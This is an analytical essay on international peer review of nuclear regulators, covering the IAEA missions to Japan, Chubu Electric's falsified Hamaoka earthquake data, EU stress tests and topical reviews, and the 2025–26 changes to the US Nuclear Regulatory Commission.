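The government requested a new full mission in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024. The NRA's departments began preparing answers to the IAEA's questions in January 2025, and staff who knew IAEA standards checked the drafts. The commissioners approved the self-assessment and action plan that October, and the NRA sent them to the IAEA on 25 November. The NRA wrote in its self-evaluation that it had actively used AI and other tools to prepare the documents faster.

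The team of 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff worked in Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026. The IAEA sent its report on 6 May, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) published it within a week. The reviewers concluded that the NRA had clear leadership, focused on safety and on effective and efficient regulation, and made its decisions transparently. They also praised the joint meetings at which the NRA reviews the results of emergency drills with all the operators that have held them. Japan's mission in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the agency had observed "a highly independent regulator".

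The findings also concerned staffing and the predictability of regulation. The shortage of experienced staff, already a theme in 2016, persists. In September 2026 the NRA adopted a personnel strategy, including recruitment, to address the ageing of its technical staff, according to the nuclear industry's association (JAIF, 2026). Adding experienced staff takes longer than changing a rule, because new inspectors need years of experience and utilities compete for the same engineers.

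Predictability is harder to interpret. Operators reasonably want to know what a review will demand and how long it will take, since a restart can take more than ten years. But a government that wants more reactors running can use the same finding to ask for easier reviews. In June 2026 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party gave Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi proposals for nuclear regulation. JAIF reported that they included a "graded approach", which concentrates regulatory effort on the largest risks, and longer intervals between a reactor's periodic inspections, based on risk assessment. The committee noted that the IRRS had also raised the graded approach. This approach is standard practice and can improve safety if it frees inspectors for more important work, so its effect on safety in Japan will depend on how the NRA uses the time it saves. Meanwhile, Takaichi's government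 has sped up restarts because of rising energy costs, according to *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (Yamaguchi, 2026).

### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka, on the Pacific coast of central Japan, is Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant. It is in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. After the Fukushima accident, the company shut down all the plant's reactors at the government's request. It applied for the reviews required for restart in 2014 for Unit 4 and in 2015 for Unit 3.

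The most important number in such a review is the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must be able to withstand. Engineers can estimate it from records of past earthquakes or by simulating how a fault would break. According to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (2026), a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, the fraud concerned the simulations. Part of the calculation uses random numbers, so each run gives a somewhat different pattern of shaking, called a wave.

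Chubu told the NRA at a review meeting on 18 January 2019 that it dealt with this by generating 20 waves for each case, using different random numbers, and calculating their average. It said it then chose the wave closest to that average, adding up the differences in all three directions of movement, as the "representative wave". This procedure is sensible because it avoids unusually weak and unusually strong results.

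In its 31 March 2026 report to the NRA, Chubu Electric (2026) admitted to two other practices. From about 2012 at the latest, staff generated many sets of 20 waves, each with its own representative, and selected the set they preferred. From 2018, they also chose a representative wave that was not the closest to the average, then picked 19 others to make it look as if it were. The company was therefore already building sets around a chosen wave when it described the proper method to the regulator.

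Suppose that single waves typically differ from the true average by 20%. The average of 20 waves then differs by only about 4.5%, which is why engineers use so many. But someone who makes 100 such sets and keeps the weakest can expect a result about 11% too low, without altering any data. Building a set around a chosen wave can lower the result further, because the analyst can discard every wave that would raise the average.

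In each case, the representative wave was the one closest to the average of the 20 waves the NRA saw, but the statement about where those 20 waves had come from was false.

The NRA broadly accepted Chubu's ground motion estimate in September 2023, more than eight years after the first meeting on the subject. In January 2026 the company announced that it had found problems and appointed a committee of outside lawyers. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), the committee reported in September that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment. It could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived. The broadcaster CBC reported that the staff had felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart and had their own theory to justify what they did.

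It is less clear how far the data understated the danger. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told parliament in November that he had received a report of ground motions 10% to 20% too low. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, replied that this figure came from a single case and was neither the average nor the maximum. The reactors stayed shut throughout, so they never ran on the basis of the false data, but the company had already passed one of the most difficult parts of the review.

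### What brought the fraud to light

Employee whistleblowers raised concerns about the data in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News. The warning that exposed the fraud went to the NRA in February 2025. The table compares the case with the reviews of the NRA.

| Date | Hamaoka | IRRS missions |
|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Staff begin choosing among many sets of waves | |
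| January 2016 | The NRA is reviewing the ground motion | First mission to the NRA |
| 2018 | Staff begin building sets around a chosen wave | |
| 2019 | Managers dismiss an internal warning | |
| January 2020 | The NRA is still reviewing the ground motion | Follow-up mission |
| 2021 | Managers dismiss another warning | |
| September 2023 | The NRA broadly accepts the ground motion | |
| February 2025 | A whistleblower contacts the NRA | The NRA has begun its self-assessment |
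| May 2025 | The NRA starts to question Chubu | |
| October 2025 | The NRA asks for the contractor's reports | The commissioners approve the self-assessment |
| December 2025 | Chubu confirms the practices internally | The IAEA has the self-assessment |
| 26 January 2026 | Inspectors enter Chubu's headquarters | The 2026 mission begins |

The request for the contractor's reports was the turning point, because the contractor had run the simulations and its reports could show which waves Chubu had left out of the sets it presented. Within about two months of the request, Chubu had confirmed the practices internally, and it made them public on 5 January 2026.

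The NRA then suspended its review. On 14 January it used Article 67 of the reactor law to order Chubu to report the facts by 31 March and the remaining matters, including the causes, as soon as it had established them. On 1 July the NRA's secretariat said the inspection of Chubu had found that the company kept committing data fraud after the regulator opened its investigation, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

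The whistleblower succeeded partly because they could go outside the company to the NRA. The reactor law lets people report safety violations directly to the regulator, and the NRA considers it a duty to deal with such reports promptly. Japan has handled whistleblower reports badly before. In 2000, a former General Electric inspector told the government that TEPCO had concealed damage at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials gave the inspector's name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the falsified records for two years.

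The NRA did better, but it was slow, taking about three months to approach Chubu and about eight to ask for the contractor's papers. Whistleblowing is also an unreliable safeguard because it depends on someone who knows the facts, recognises that they matter and will risk their career to report them. At Hamaoka, the fraud went on for about 13 years before someone reported it.

### Why the missions did not find it

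IRRS teams review a regulator's procedures. In 2016 and 2020 the NRA had a demanding procedure for earthquake hazards, which it followed over many meetings, and the 2016 team was right to call its reviews of restart applications strict. The procedure was sound and the NRA applied it properly, but the Hamaoka data that went into it were false.

The reviewers also relied on what the NRA told and showed them, so they could hardly have discovered a deception that had fooled the NRA itself. The NRA's specialists had studied the Hamaoka file for years without noticing the fraud, and a foreign expert with a few hours to cover all of safety assessment would not have noticed it either.

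This defence is better than the one available to the 2007 team, which had most of the facts about NISA's independence. Still, a mission could have asked how the regulator checks data it does not produce, a procedural question that requires no suspicion of a particular company. Mitsuta argues that the NRA starts its reviews from operators' evaluations and does not check the data behind them. The presentation's example comes from opponents of ageing reactors, who say the NRA never looked at the original data from metal samples used to judge how far the reactor vessel at Takahama Unit 1 had deteriorated.

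FoE Japan is a campaign group, and its account of Takahama is one side of a dispute. But Hamaoka supports the general point, since the NRA asked for the underlying reports only after it received a tip. The NRA could have asked for a record of every simulation, including those the company didn't use. It could also have rerun some of the 225 cases with its own random numbers. A long series of company results below the regulator's own would have been very hard to explain as chance.

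Such checks cost money and need specialists, whom the NRA already struggles to recruit. A regulator cannot recalculate everything, which is one reason the law gives operators prime responsibility for safety, but it can recalculate a sample that the operator cannot predict. A foreign reviewer could quickly find out whether the regulator does this.

### The consequences for Chubu and the NRA

Chubu's president, Kingo Hayashi, and chairman, Satoru Katsuno, resigned at the end of September 2026, and the company decided to withdraw both restart applications. It also announced a special loss of 380 billion yen, roughly $2.5 billion (Nippon.com, *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). In November METI ordered the company to improve its management because of the Hamaoka case and two other matters. Chubu replied on November 26 with 36 measures, whose progress an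 outside committee will check, and asked seven former executives to return part of their pay (日本時事新聞, *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出*, 2026).

The NRA has not yet decided what penalty to impose on Chubu. On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of its four categories and that the authorities expected to punish the company before the end of the year. Withdrawing the applications does not end the case, because the secretariat found that Chubu had broken safety management rules.

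Two days later the NRA had to apologise for its own handling of data. Tatsumi had asked for the documents behind Yamanaka's answer on the 10% to 20% figure, and staff sent charts they had remade with AI. *Shimbun Akahata*, the newspaper of Tatsumi's party, reports that the first version contained unreadable characters. The replacement labelled the vertical axis "acceleration" instead of "velocity", and its curves differed from the original. Yamanaka said an employee had wanted to make a blurred figure easier to read and that using AI for this was not appropriate. He told the secretariat to consider whether staff should use generative AI for such documents at all, and to check the accuracy of anything they produce with it.

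## The European Union's compulsory peer reviews

Japan's government chose when to invite the foreign teams that examined its regulators. Governments in the European Union gave up part of that choice in 2009, when they adopted a directive, a law that every member state must write into its own legislation. It requires each state to invite an international review of its nuclear regulation at least once every ten years. In 2014 they added joint reviews of one technical subject at least every six years, though each state still licenses its own reactors.

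### The stress tests of 2011 and 2012

The joint reviews grew out of an exercise the EU improvised after Fukushima. Two weeks after the accident, heads of government asked for a safety assessment of every nuclear plant in the Union. These "stress tests" examined what would happen if an earthquake or flood exceeded the designers' assumptions and the plant lost its power or cooling. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) advises the EU and brings together national regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive. ENSREG and the Commission agreed the method on 24 May 2011, according to Modern Power Systems.

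Operators assessed their own plants by the end of October, and national regulators checked the results and reported by the end of the year. According to ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), 80 reviewers from 24 nations then assessed 17 national reports. They visited one plant in each country, which the energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, thought was too few. AFP's *Brussels unhappy with Europe nuclear stress tests* (2012) reports that he and ENSREG agreed on more visits. Teams went to eight more stations (NS Energy).

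According to the European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), the tests covered 165 reactors (132 in operation in the EU, 13 that closed after the tests began, 15 in Ukraine and five in Switzerland), and the teams visited 23 sites. The EU alone had 58 sites, so reviewers assessed most plants only from documents. No law required any state to take part, but all 14 EU members with operating plants did.

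National regulators concluded that no plant had to close for technical reasons. The Commission passed this on with the warning that it had no power to make such a judgement itself. Nearly every plant needed improvements, however, and the tests identified hundreds of them:

- At four reactors in two countries, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power, the means of removing heat, or both.
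- Ten reactors had no instruments on site to measure earthquakes.
- Many plants still lacked protective measures that governments had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

The last of these weakens the case for national regulation alone the most, because it means regulators in several countries had let known improvements wait for 25 years or more.

Seven countries already had mobile equipment, such as diesel generators, for a total loss of power, and most of the others planned to buy it. Operators also began installing protected fixed equipment and improving their plans for severe accidents. The Commission, relying on figures from the French regulator, estimated that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor. Regulators drew up national action plans, which their peers were to review in April 2013. The Commission wanted the vast majority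 of the work finished by 2015.

A study for Greenpeace by Antonia Wenisch and Oda Becker, summarised by WISE International, objected that the tests had no pass or fail criteria and that the people who ran and checked them were biased. The first objection is correct. Nobody had set how many hours a plant must survive without power, so no plant could fail, and the list of weaknesses is more useful than the conclusion that no plant had to close. The second is partly right, since operators assessed their own plants, but foreign reviewers and published reports made it riskier for them to omit anything serious.

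The stress tests also left out emergency plans outside the plants, although some NGOs had asked for their inclusion and 111 reactors in the EU had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. A separate group handled security, but it did not look at individual plants. Even so, the stress tests assessed every plant on the same concrete question, whereas the 2007 mission to Japan had studied how a regulator worked. TEPCO's plans for Fukushima Daiichi would have done badly on that question.

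### What the directives require

*Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009) turned general principles like those of the Convention on Nuclear Safety into EU law. It covers more kinds of facilities than the Convention does, including research reactors and fuel factories. In its report on the stress tests, the Commission called the 2009 rules on regulators' independence minimal and pointed out that the EU had no agreed way to set technical standards. Governments amended the directive in July 2014 through Directive 2014/87/Euratom.

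The amendment added a safety objective. States must require that nuclear installations prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid both early releases that leave too little time for emergency measures and large releases that require protective measures without limits in area or time. The objective applies in full to installations that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older installations, it is a reference point for "reasonably practicable" improvements. The Vienna Declaration, which the parties to the Convention adopted seven months later, has much the same content but is not legally binding.

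The new rules on independence are more specific than the Convention's "effective separation". A regulator may not seek or take instructions from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It must have its own budget, enough qualified staff and procedures for conflicts of interest. It must also be able to publish safety information without another body's permission, unless security or a similar interest is at stake. A reviewer can check most of these points from documents. NISA, whose parent ministry also promoted nuclear power, would have had trouble meeting the rule on instructions. But the directive does not forbid a state from placing its regulator inside a ministry.

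The amended directive requires three kinds of outside review. Every ten years, states must have their national framework and regulator reviewed, which they usually do by inviting an IRRS mission. This duty dates from 2009, according to the German Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*. Every six years, a topical peer review covers one technical subject in all member states with relevant installations. After an accident that calls for emergency measures outside the site, the state must invite an international review without undue delay.

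The ten-yearly review requirement covers most of what Switzerland proposed for the whole world in 2011 and failed to get. But states are only required to invite the reviewers. Each state decides which parts of its system they examine, and it must report the outcome to the other member states and the Commission but need not publish it. The directive's preamble calls these reviews "advice by peers rather than control or judgement" and repeats the IAEA's statement that they are neither an inspection nor an audit.

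### What the Commission can take to court

The Commission can take a member state that breaks EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine a state that ignores its ruling. The Convention has nothing comparable. The Commission opened proceedings against 12 states that missed the July 2011 deadline for writing the first nuclear safety directive into national law. Most of them had no nuclear power plants, but Belgium, Slovakia and the United Kingdom did. By October 2012 only Poland and Portugal had not finished.

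The Commission could also sue a state that denied its regulator a budget, went ten years without inviting a review, or refused to carry out a topical assessment. It could not sue over the safety of a particular reactor as such, because the directive leaves that judgement to the national regulator.

A peer reviewer's finding falls somewhere in between. The directive requires "appropriate follow-up measures" on "relevant findings", so a state that ignored every finding would be in breach, but it would have a good defence if its regulator had considered a finding and decided that the remedy was not reasonably practicable. To win, the Commission would need to show that the regulator's technical judgement was wrong, and it is only an observer in topical reviews.

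### The ageing review and the Petten reactor

The first topical review, in 2017 and 2018, dealt with ageing. Radiation makes the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, cable insulation degrades and buried pipes corrode. Many European plants were approaching the end of their design lives. Sixteen EU countries, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine took part. The review covered 153 power reactors and 16 research reactors, according to a German fact sheet, BMUV's *Erstes themenbezogenes Peer Review*.

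The review followed the method of the stress tests. Operators assessed themselves, regulators wrote national reports, and experts from other countries and members of the public sent more than 2,300 questions before a week-long workshop in Luxembourg. According to the European Commission's *First topical peer review on managing the ageing of nuclear installations* (2018), the reviewers found no major deficiencies at power plants, all of which had ageing programmes. They also defined an "expected level of performance" in 19 areas, which gave regulators a common benchmark that the stress tests had lacked. Research reactors did worse, because neither their operators nor their regulators dealt with ageing systematically.

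One of them was the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, which makes isotopes for medicine. The reviewers found that it did not yet have an overall ageing programme. The Dutch regulator, ANVS, describes what followed in its *National Action Plan on Ageing Management* (2023). In 2019 the operator committed to finishing the programme in time for an IAEA mission on the reactor's continued operation, then planned for 2020. It delivered the programme in 2020, and ANVS assessed it. By 2021 ANVS had also added conditions on ageing to the reactor's licence and set up a programme of inspections, two years before its own deadline. The IAEA mission took place in 2022, and in December 2023 ANVS marked the finding as completed, with an IAEA follow-up visit due in 2024.

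A finding by foreign reviewers therefore led, within about three years, to a working programme and a binding licence condition. It is less certain how much of this the topical review caused, because the operator was already preparing for the IAEA mission. The review probably contributed the published deadline and the regulator's duty to account for it.

At the smaller training reactor in Delft, the same kind of licence change was delayed from 2024 to 2025 or 2026 because ANVS decided to rewrite the whole licence. ANVS judged that the delay had no direct effect on safety, and nobody outside the Netherlands had to agree. The 2023 update was the last, and ANVS moved the remaining items into its reports under the Convention. ENSREG's web page *TPR I National Action Plans* states that the plans belong to the individual member states.

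### The fire review

The second topical review covered fire protection, and 18 EU members took part with Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Fire matters because it can disable several safety systems at once, including the backups. National regulators chose the 122 installations to be assessed. The review's team leaders could recommend additions, but each country made the final choice, so it could in principle have left out a weak plant.

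According to ENSREG's *2nd Topical Peer Review Summary Report* (2025), participants and members of the public sent 2,691 questions or sets of questions. The reviewers found no critical deficiencies and listed 56 areas for improvement, 43 of which the countries had reported themselves. France had included both of its areas in its own report, according to ASNR's *Protection of French nuclear installations against the risk of fire*. They concerned water sprays and the collection of contaminated firefighting water at fuel cycle facilities.

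The other 13 are the best measure of what the foreign experts added, and some are serious. At research reactors in Budapest and at Świerk in Poland, the reviewers found that duplicate safety equipment, such as diesel generators, was not separated well enough, so a single fire might destroy both sets. Four concerned fire and earthquakes together, at the Borssele plant in the Netherlands, Cernavodă in Romania, Paks in Hungary and the two Finnish plants. At Borssele, the automatic extinguishing systems might not work after the strongest earthquake that the plant must withstand. Regulators had examined earthquakes in the stress tests more than a decade earlier, but it took foreign specialists to point out these gaps.

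Reviewers worked mostly from national reports, which drew on the operators' own assessments, and visited only a few research reactors. They would probably have missed false data of the kind that Chubu Electric gave Japan's regulator. The review's board also reported difficulty in covering so wide a subject with so few experts, 42 of them nominated by the states.

Unlike the Convention's review meetings, the topical reviews are largely open. ENSREG published the national reports, the questions and answers, and a report on each country that names the installations at fault. Outsiders could also submit questions. The Joint Project (2025), a group that works on nuclear risk, hired Oda Becker, co-author of the Greenpeace study, to question the regulators and analyse their answers. Few others submitted questions, and stakeholders sent only 130 of the 2,691.

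Participating countries then had to write national action plans. Britain takes part voluntarily now that it has left the EU, and ONR's *UK National Action Plan* (2026) covers three findings, all of which Britain had reported itself. One was that the operator of a closed reactor at Dounreay in Scotland had not linked its everyday limits on combustible material to its safety analysis. The operator rewrote its guidance, and ONR closed the finding after checking the evidence. A fuel factory at Springfields has until March 2027 to produce a method for assessing fires that coincide with other hazards. A third topical review is to run from 2027 to 2031, and *Topical Peer Reviews*, published by ENSREG, says ENSREG's members are still discussing its subject.

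### Temelín

No reviewer in any of these exercises could close a plant, and governments had made sure that EU law would not do so indirectly. The directive's preamble states that each member may decide its own energy mix. The Union had been much tougher with countries that wanted to join, when it made closing old Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership, but it has no such leverage over existing members.

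Austria, which voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, has long tested how much a country can influence its neighbours' reactors. When the Czech Republic started its Temelín plant in 2000, about 60 kilometres from the border, Austrian protesters blocked the crossings. That December the two governments agreed at Melk, with the Commission as mediator, to exchange information and examine the plant's safety, which calmed the dispute but did not end it.

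The province of Upper Austria also asked an Austrian court to order Temelín's owner, the utility ČEZ, to stop the plant from affecting the province's land. Austrian law protected installations with an Austrian licence from such orders, but Austrian courts did not extend this protection to plants licensed abroad. In October 2009, four months after the directive, the Court of Justice ruled that disregarding a Czech licence while respecting Austrian ones was unlawful discrimination.

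EU law therefore protects national licensing from neighbouring countries as well as from the Commission. This is sensible, because plants could hardly operate if courts in every nearby country could overrule the regulator. But it leaves a state like Austria with peer review, diplomacy and the option of suing another government for a breach of EU law. Austria was the only member to abstain when ENSREG endorsed the stress test report in April 2012.

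### Ostrovets

Lithuania had even less leverage in its dispute with Belarus, which is outside the EU. Belarus built two Russian-designed reactors at Ostrovets, near the border and about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. It had agreed to carry out a stress test by the EU method, although no law required it to, and an ENSREG team visited the site in March 2018. The team's report, published that July, was positive overall and made recommendations on earthquakes, loss of power and cooling, and severe accidents.

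Belarus published an action plan in 2019 and connected its first reactor to the grid on 3 November 2020. ENSREG's experts did not return to check progress on the most urgent recommendations until February 2021, three months later. They had no power to delay the start until they had visited. Belarus could have refused the review, so the EU still gained information and probably some improvements that it would not otherwise have had.

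The review could not settle Lithuania's main complaint, about the site, because a stress test assesses only how well a plant would cope at its given location. The complaint went instead to the parties to the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental assessment across borders, who found in February 2019 that Belarus had broken the treaty's rules in choosing Ostrovets. By then the reactors were nearly built, and that treaty cannot stop a plant either. Lithuania had passed a law in 2017 to keep the plant's electricity off its market, and it halted power trade with Belarus on the day the first reactor joined the grid. The second reactor entered commercial operation in 2023.

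## The United States changes its own regulator from 2025

In 2025 the United States, which has the most power reactors of any country, set out to license new ones faster and gave the White House more say over its nuclear regulator's rules. This made the regulator less independent, while the European Union had been making its members' regulators more so. European directives don't apply in the United States, so the only regular international check on its regulator is the Convention's review meeting, unless the country invites an IRRS mission.

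In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a body that later became the Department of Energy. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the president nominates the five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

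### The executive orders

The first order, signed by President Donald Trump on 18 February 2025, applied to all independent regulatory agencies. The NRC had long been exempt from sending its draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for review. The order ended the exemption and required the agencies' chairs to coordinate their policies and priorities with the president's staff. OMB's review covers rules but not individual licences.

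On 23 May 2025 Trump signed several orders on nuclear power, including Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It sets a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and directs the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

The order requires the NRC to write fixed deadlines into its rules. The agency must make a final decision within 18 months on building and operating a new reactor, and within a year on continuing to run an existing one. It may pause the countdown only if the applicant fails to do its part. The deadlines are enforced by caps on the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants, so the agency loses money if a review overruns.

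Eighteen months is demanding but not unreasonable. The NRC took about 26 months to grant Kairos Power a permit for its Hermes test reactor and 16 months for the similar Hermes 2, though those permits covered only construction. It also spent almost two years on an application from the company Oklo, then refused it in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information on the worst credible accident. The NRC could still refuse such an application under a deadline, but reviewers short of time might accept weak evidence instead.

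The order also tells the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations in consultation with OMB and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme. Proposals were due within nine months and final rules within 18, by 23 November 2026. Among other things, the NRC must reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, make inspections less burdensome, and set a high bar for requiring design changes once construction has started.

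The order requires job cuts at the NRC but allows some functions, including the licensing of new reactors, to grow. It requires at least 20 officials to work on the new rules. It also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress created to advise the NRC, to the minimum the law permits.

### The removal of a commissioner

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The law that created the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

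The dismissal may affect the regulator's independence more than OMB's review of rules does. OMB reviews only regulations, but a commissioner who expects to be dismissed for displeasing the president has a reason to consider the president's wishes in every vote, including votes on licences. Foreign reviewers cannot settle whether Congress can restrict the president's power to dismiss commissioners, which is a question for American courts.

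### Test reactors without an NRC licence

The American Public Power Association reported that another of the May orders concerned reactor testing at the Department of Energy. The NRC has no authority over the department's own test and research reactors, and the department used this exception to authorise reactors that private companies design and build. In August 2025 it chose 11 projects for a Reactor Pilot Program, which aimed to have three reactors running by 4 July 2026.

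The programme met its goal. The Department of Energy announced that the first reactor, Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, at the department's Idaho laboratory. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 came second, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X, the fourth, started up on the morning of 4 July, according to the Department of Energy (2026). These were "zero-power" tests, which produce almost no heat, so they carry little danger but provide little evidence of how a reactor behaves when it has to be cooled.

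Oklo, which the NRC had turned down in 2022, went further with a different reactor, its Groves test reactor in Texas. Groves reached criticality in August 2026, less than a year after construction began. World Nuclear News reports in *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) that the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November.

The department has regulated reactors at its own laboratories for decades, so it has expertise. But it also inherited the job of promoting nuclear energy from the old Atomic Energy Commission, and in this programme it picked the projects, had a presidential deadline to meet and judged whether each reactor was safe to start. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974, and Article 8 of the Convention requires the same separation for power plants. Because the Convention does not cover test reactors, other parties have little basis for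 questioning the arrangement.

The test programme could still affect commercial plants. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed in testing a design. The rule the NRC adopted in October 2026 is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reprints the agency's announcement, companies may use the departments' test data but must still show that they meet NRC requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC can therefore still make its own judgement, though its staff will have less time to do so.

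### How far the rewriting had got

This was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order, a month before the deadline for all the changes. A rule on contested hearings, in which members of the public can challenge a licence, followed on 30 October. It is meant to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

On 12 November the NRC announced a rule narrowing the advisory committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, such as new types of reactor. The agency issued it as a "direct final rule", which skips the usual proposal stage and is meant for changes unlikely to meet serious objections. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

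The largest part was running late. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal in July, more than four months after the order's deadline for proposals. In September, with ten weeks left, Newsroom America still listed as a proposal the broad overhaul of licensing and oversight, which would apply to both existing and new plants.

The NRC's staff have also proposed changes to reactor inspections, partly in response to the order, so that inspectors spend more time on the issues that matter most for safety. Fines are unlikely to be the burden the order was meant to address, since the agency imposed no civil penalties on operating power reactors from 2022 to 2024, although it sent them 30 notices of violation.

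### Slow licensing or remote risks

To justify the changes, the order says that companies completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. It says the NRC has tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without weighing the costs, and that the NRC's hourly fees reward slow reviews. It adds that other energy sources also carry risks, such as air pollution. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, says it has called for significant reform for over a decade.

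Some of this is hard to dispute, because a regulator that counts only the risks of approving a reactor will tend to overlook the harm from the coal or gas plant that runs instead. Congress was also pushing for speed before Trump returned to office in 2025. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to add the efficient licensing and deployment of nuclear technology to its mission statement.

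But the record does not show that licensing was the main obstacle. According to the order, the NRC authorised more reactors after 1978 than companies finished. At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the owners had licences for two reactors but abandoned them half-built in 2017 because of the cost. Faster decisions would reduce the cost of waiting, but a large reactor would still be expensive to build.

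The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours advanced reactors, opposes White House review of NRC rules. It argues that the rules need specialised expertise, that errors could have grave consequences, that the public needs to trust the NRC's rulemaking, and that rules which change with each administration would harm critical infrastructure. This last point should worry the industry most, because a reactor runs for 60 years or more, under many presidents.

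Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, replies that the agency was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. The first claim is right, since presidents have always chosen the commissioners and OMB has long handled the budget request. The Convention requires a regulator to be effectively separate from those who promote nuclear power, not from elected government in general, but a White House that wants to quadruple nuclear capacity is promoting nuclear power.

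Losing experienced staff could do more lasting damage than any single rule, because a later government can restore a regulation much faster than it can train a reactor inspector. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to cut jobs while rewriting its rulebook and deciding applications faster. In October 2024, the agency's inspector general had already listed recruiting and keeping skilled staff among its most serious challenges. When a government funding lapse stopped normal work in October 2025, the NRC said on its website that critical safety functions and essential work under the order would continue.

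### What foreign reviewers had checked

An IRRS team reviewed the NRC in October 2010. It made two recommendations and 20 suggestions, and noted 25 good practices. The team asked the NRC to bring its requirements closer to the IAEA's safety standards, but accepted its argument that continuous inspections meet the intent of a ten-yearly safety review. A follow-up mission in 2014 closed one of the recommendations and 19 of the suggestions, and added a suggestion on plants moving into decommissioning. In 2016 the United States sent the IAEA a final letter on the remaining items.

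These results are good, but they describe an earlier NRC. The 2010 mission covered only operating reactors, so no IRRS team has examined how the agency licenses new ones, the process the orders change most. The team's favourable view of American safety reviews also relied on a strong inspection programme, and inspections are now being revised.

At the Convention's 2023 meeting, the country group that reviewed the United States had already recorded as a challenge that the United States should decide on the scope and timing of a new mission. In its next report, the NRC replied that it was "currently evaluating" the idea.

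### The report to the 2026 meeting

The NRC finished the tenth US national report in August 2025, three months after the May orders, and published it in May 2026, after the review meeting ended. Its chapter on the regulator's independence describes the February order, including the end of the exemption from White House review, and says the NRC was still evaluating the order. The chapter does not mention the May order.

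The report also states twice that a president can remove commissioners only for cause, but neither passage mentions that Trump had dismissed a commissioner two months earlier. The section on staff describes recruitment, training and a new system for tracking skills, but not the job cuts that the order required. These passages do not misstate the law, but they omit what was happening in practice. The same weakness misled the IRRS team in Japan in 2007, which judged NISA's independence largely by what the law said.

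Other parties could read the orders and ask about them, but it is not yet public whether they did. The United States usually publishes its answers to their questions. Its answers on the ninth report came out in February 2024, 11 months after the meeting, and a list on the NRC's website in July 2026 showed none for the tenth. The country group's findings are not public either. The next national report will probably repeat them, as the tenth repeated the 2023 findings, but it is not due until nearer the 2029 meeting.

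The timing would have limited the review even if every document had been open. The NRC proposed its rule on test data on 2 April 2026, more than three months after the deadline for questions, and the broad overhaul came months later. A government that rewrites its rules in 18 months can finish between two review meetings, leaving its peers to comment only on what it has already done.

### Who could object

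Because the record is closed, the public also cannot see whether any party objected in Vienna. An international body could object in public, but none could stop the changes. The IAEA's director general could criticise them, and its member states could pass a resolution, as they did over Zaporizhzhia. The parties to the Convention could ask for consultations or call an extraordinary meeting, but neither step leads to a penalty.

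An objector would also have to say which duty the United States had broken. The Convention sets no minimum time for a licence review, so the deadlines alone would not breach it. The job cuts could breach it if they left the NRC without the "adequate" staff that Article 8 requires, but the treaty does not define "adequate". The strongest complaint would be about effective separation, because a White House committed to expanding nuclear power now reviews the NRC's rules and has dismissed a commissioner. The United States could answer that the NRC is still a separate agency and that its commissioners, not the president, decide on licences.

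Other regulators also have practical reasons to be careful about criticising the NRC openly. It is one of the main suppliers of the experts on whom peer review depends, and it supports more than ten IAEA missions of this kind a year, often with senior staff. It also exchanges technical information with agencies in more than 50 countries.

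## Proposals to govern frontier AI on the nuclear safety model

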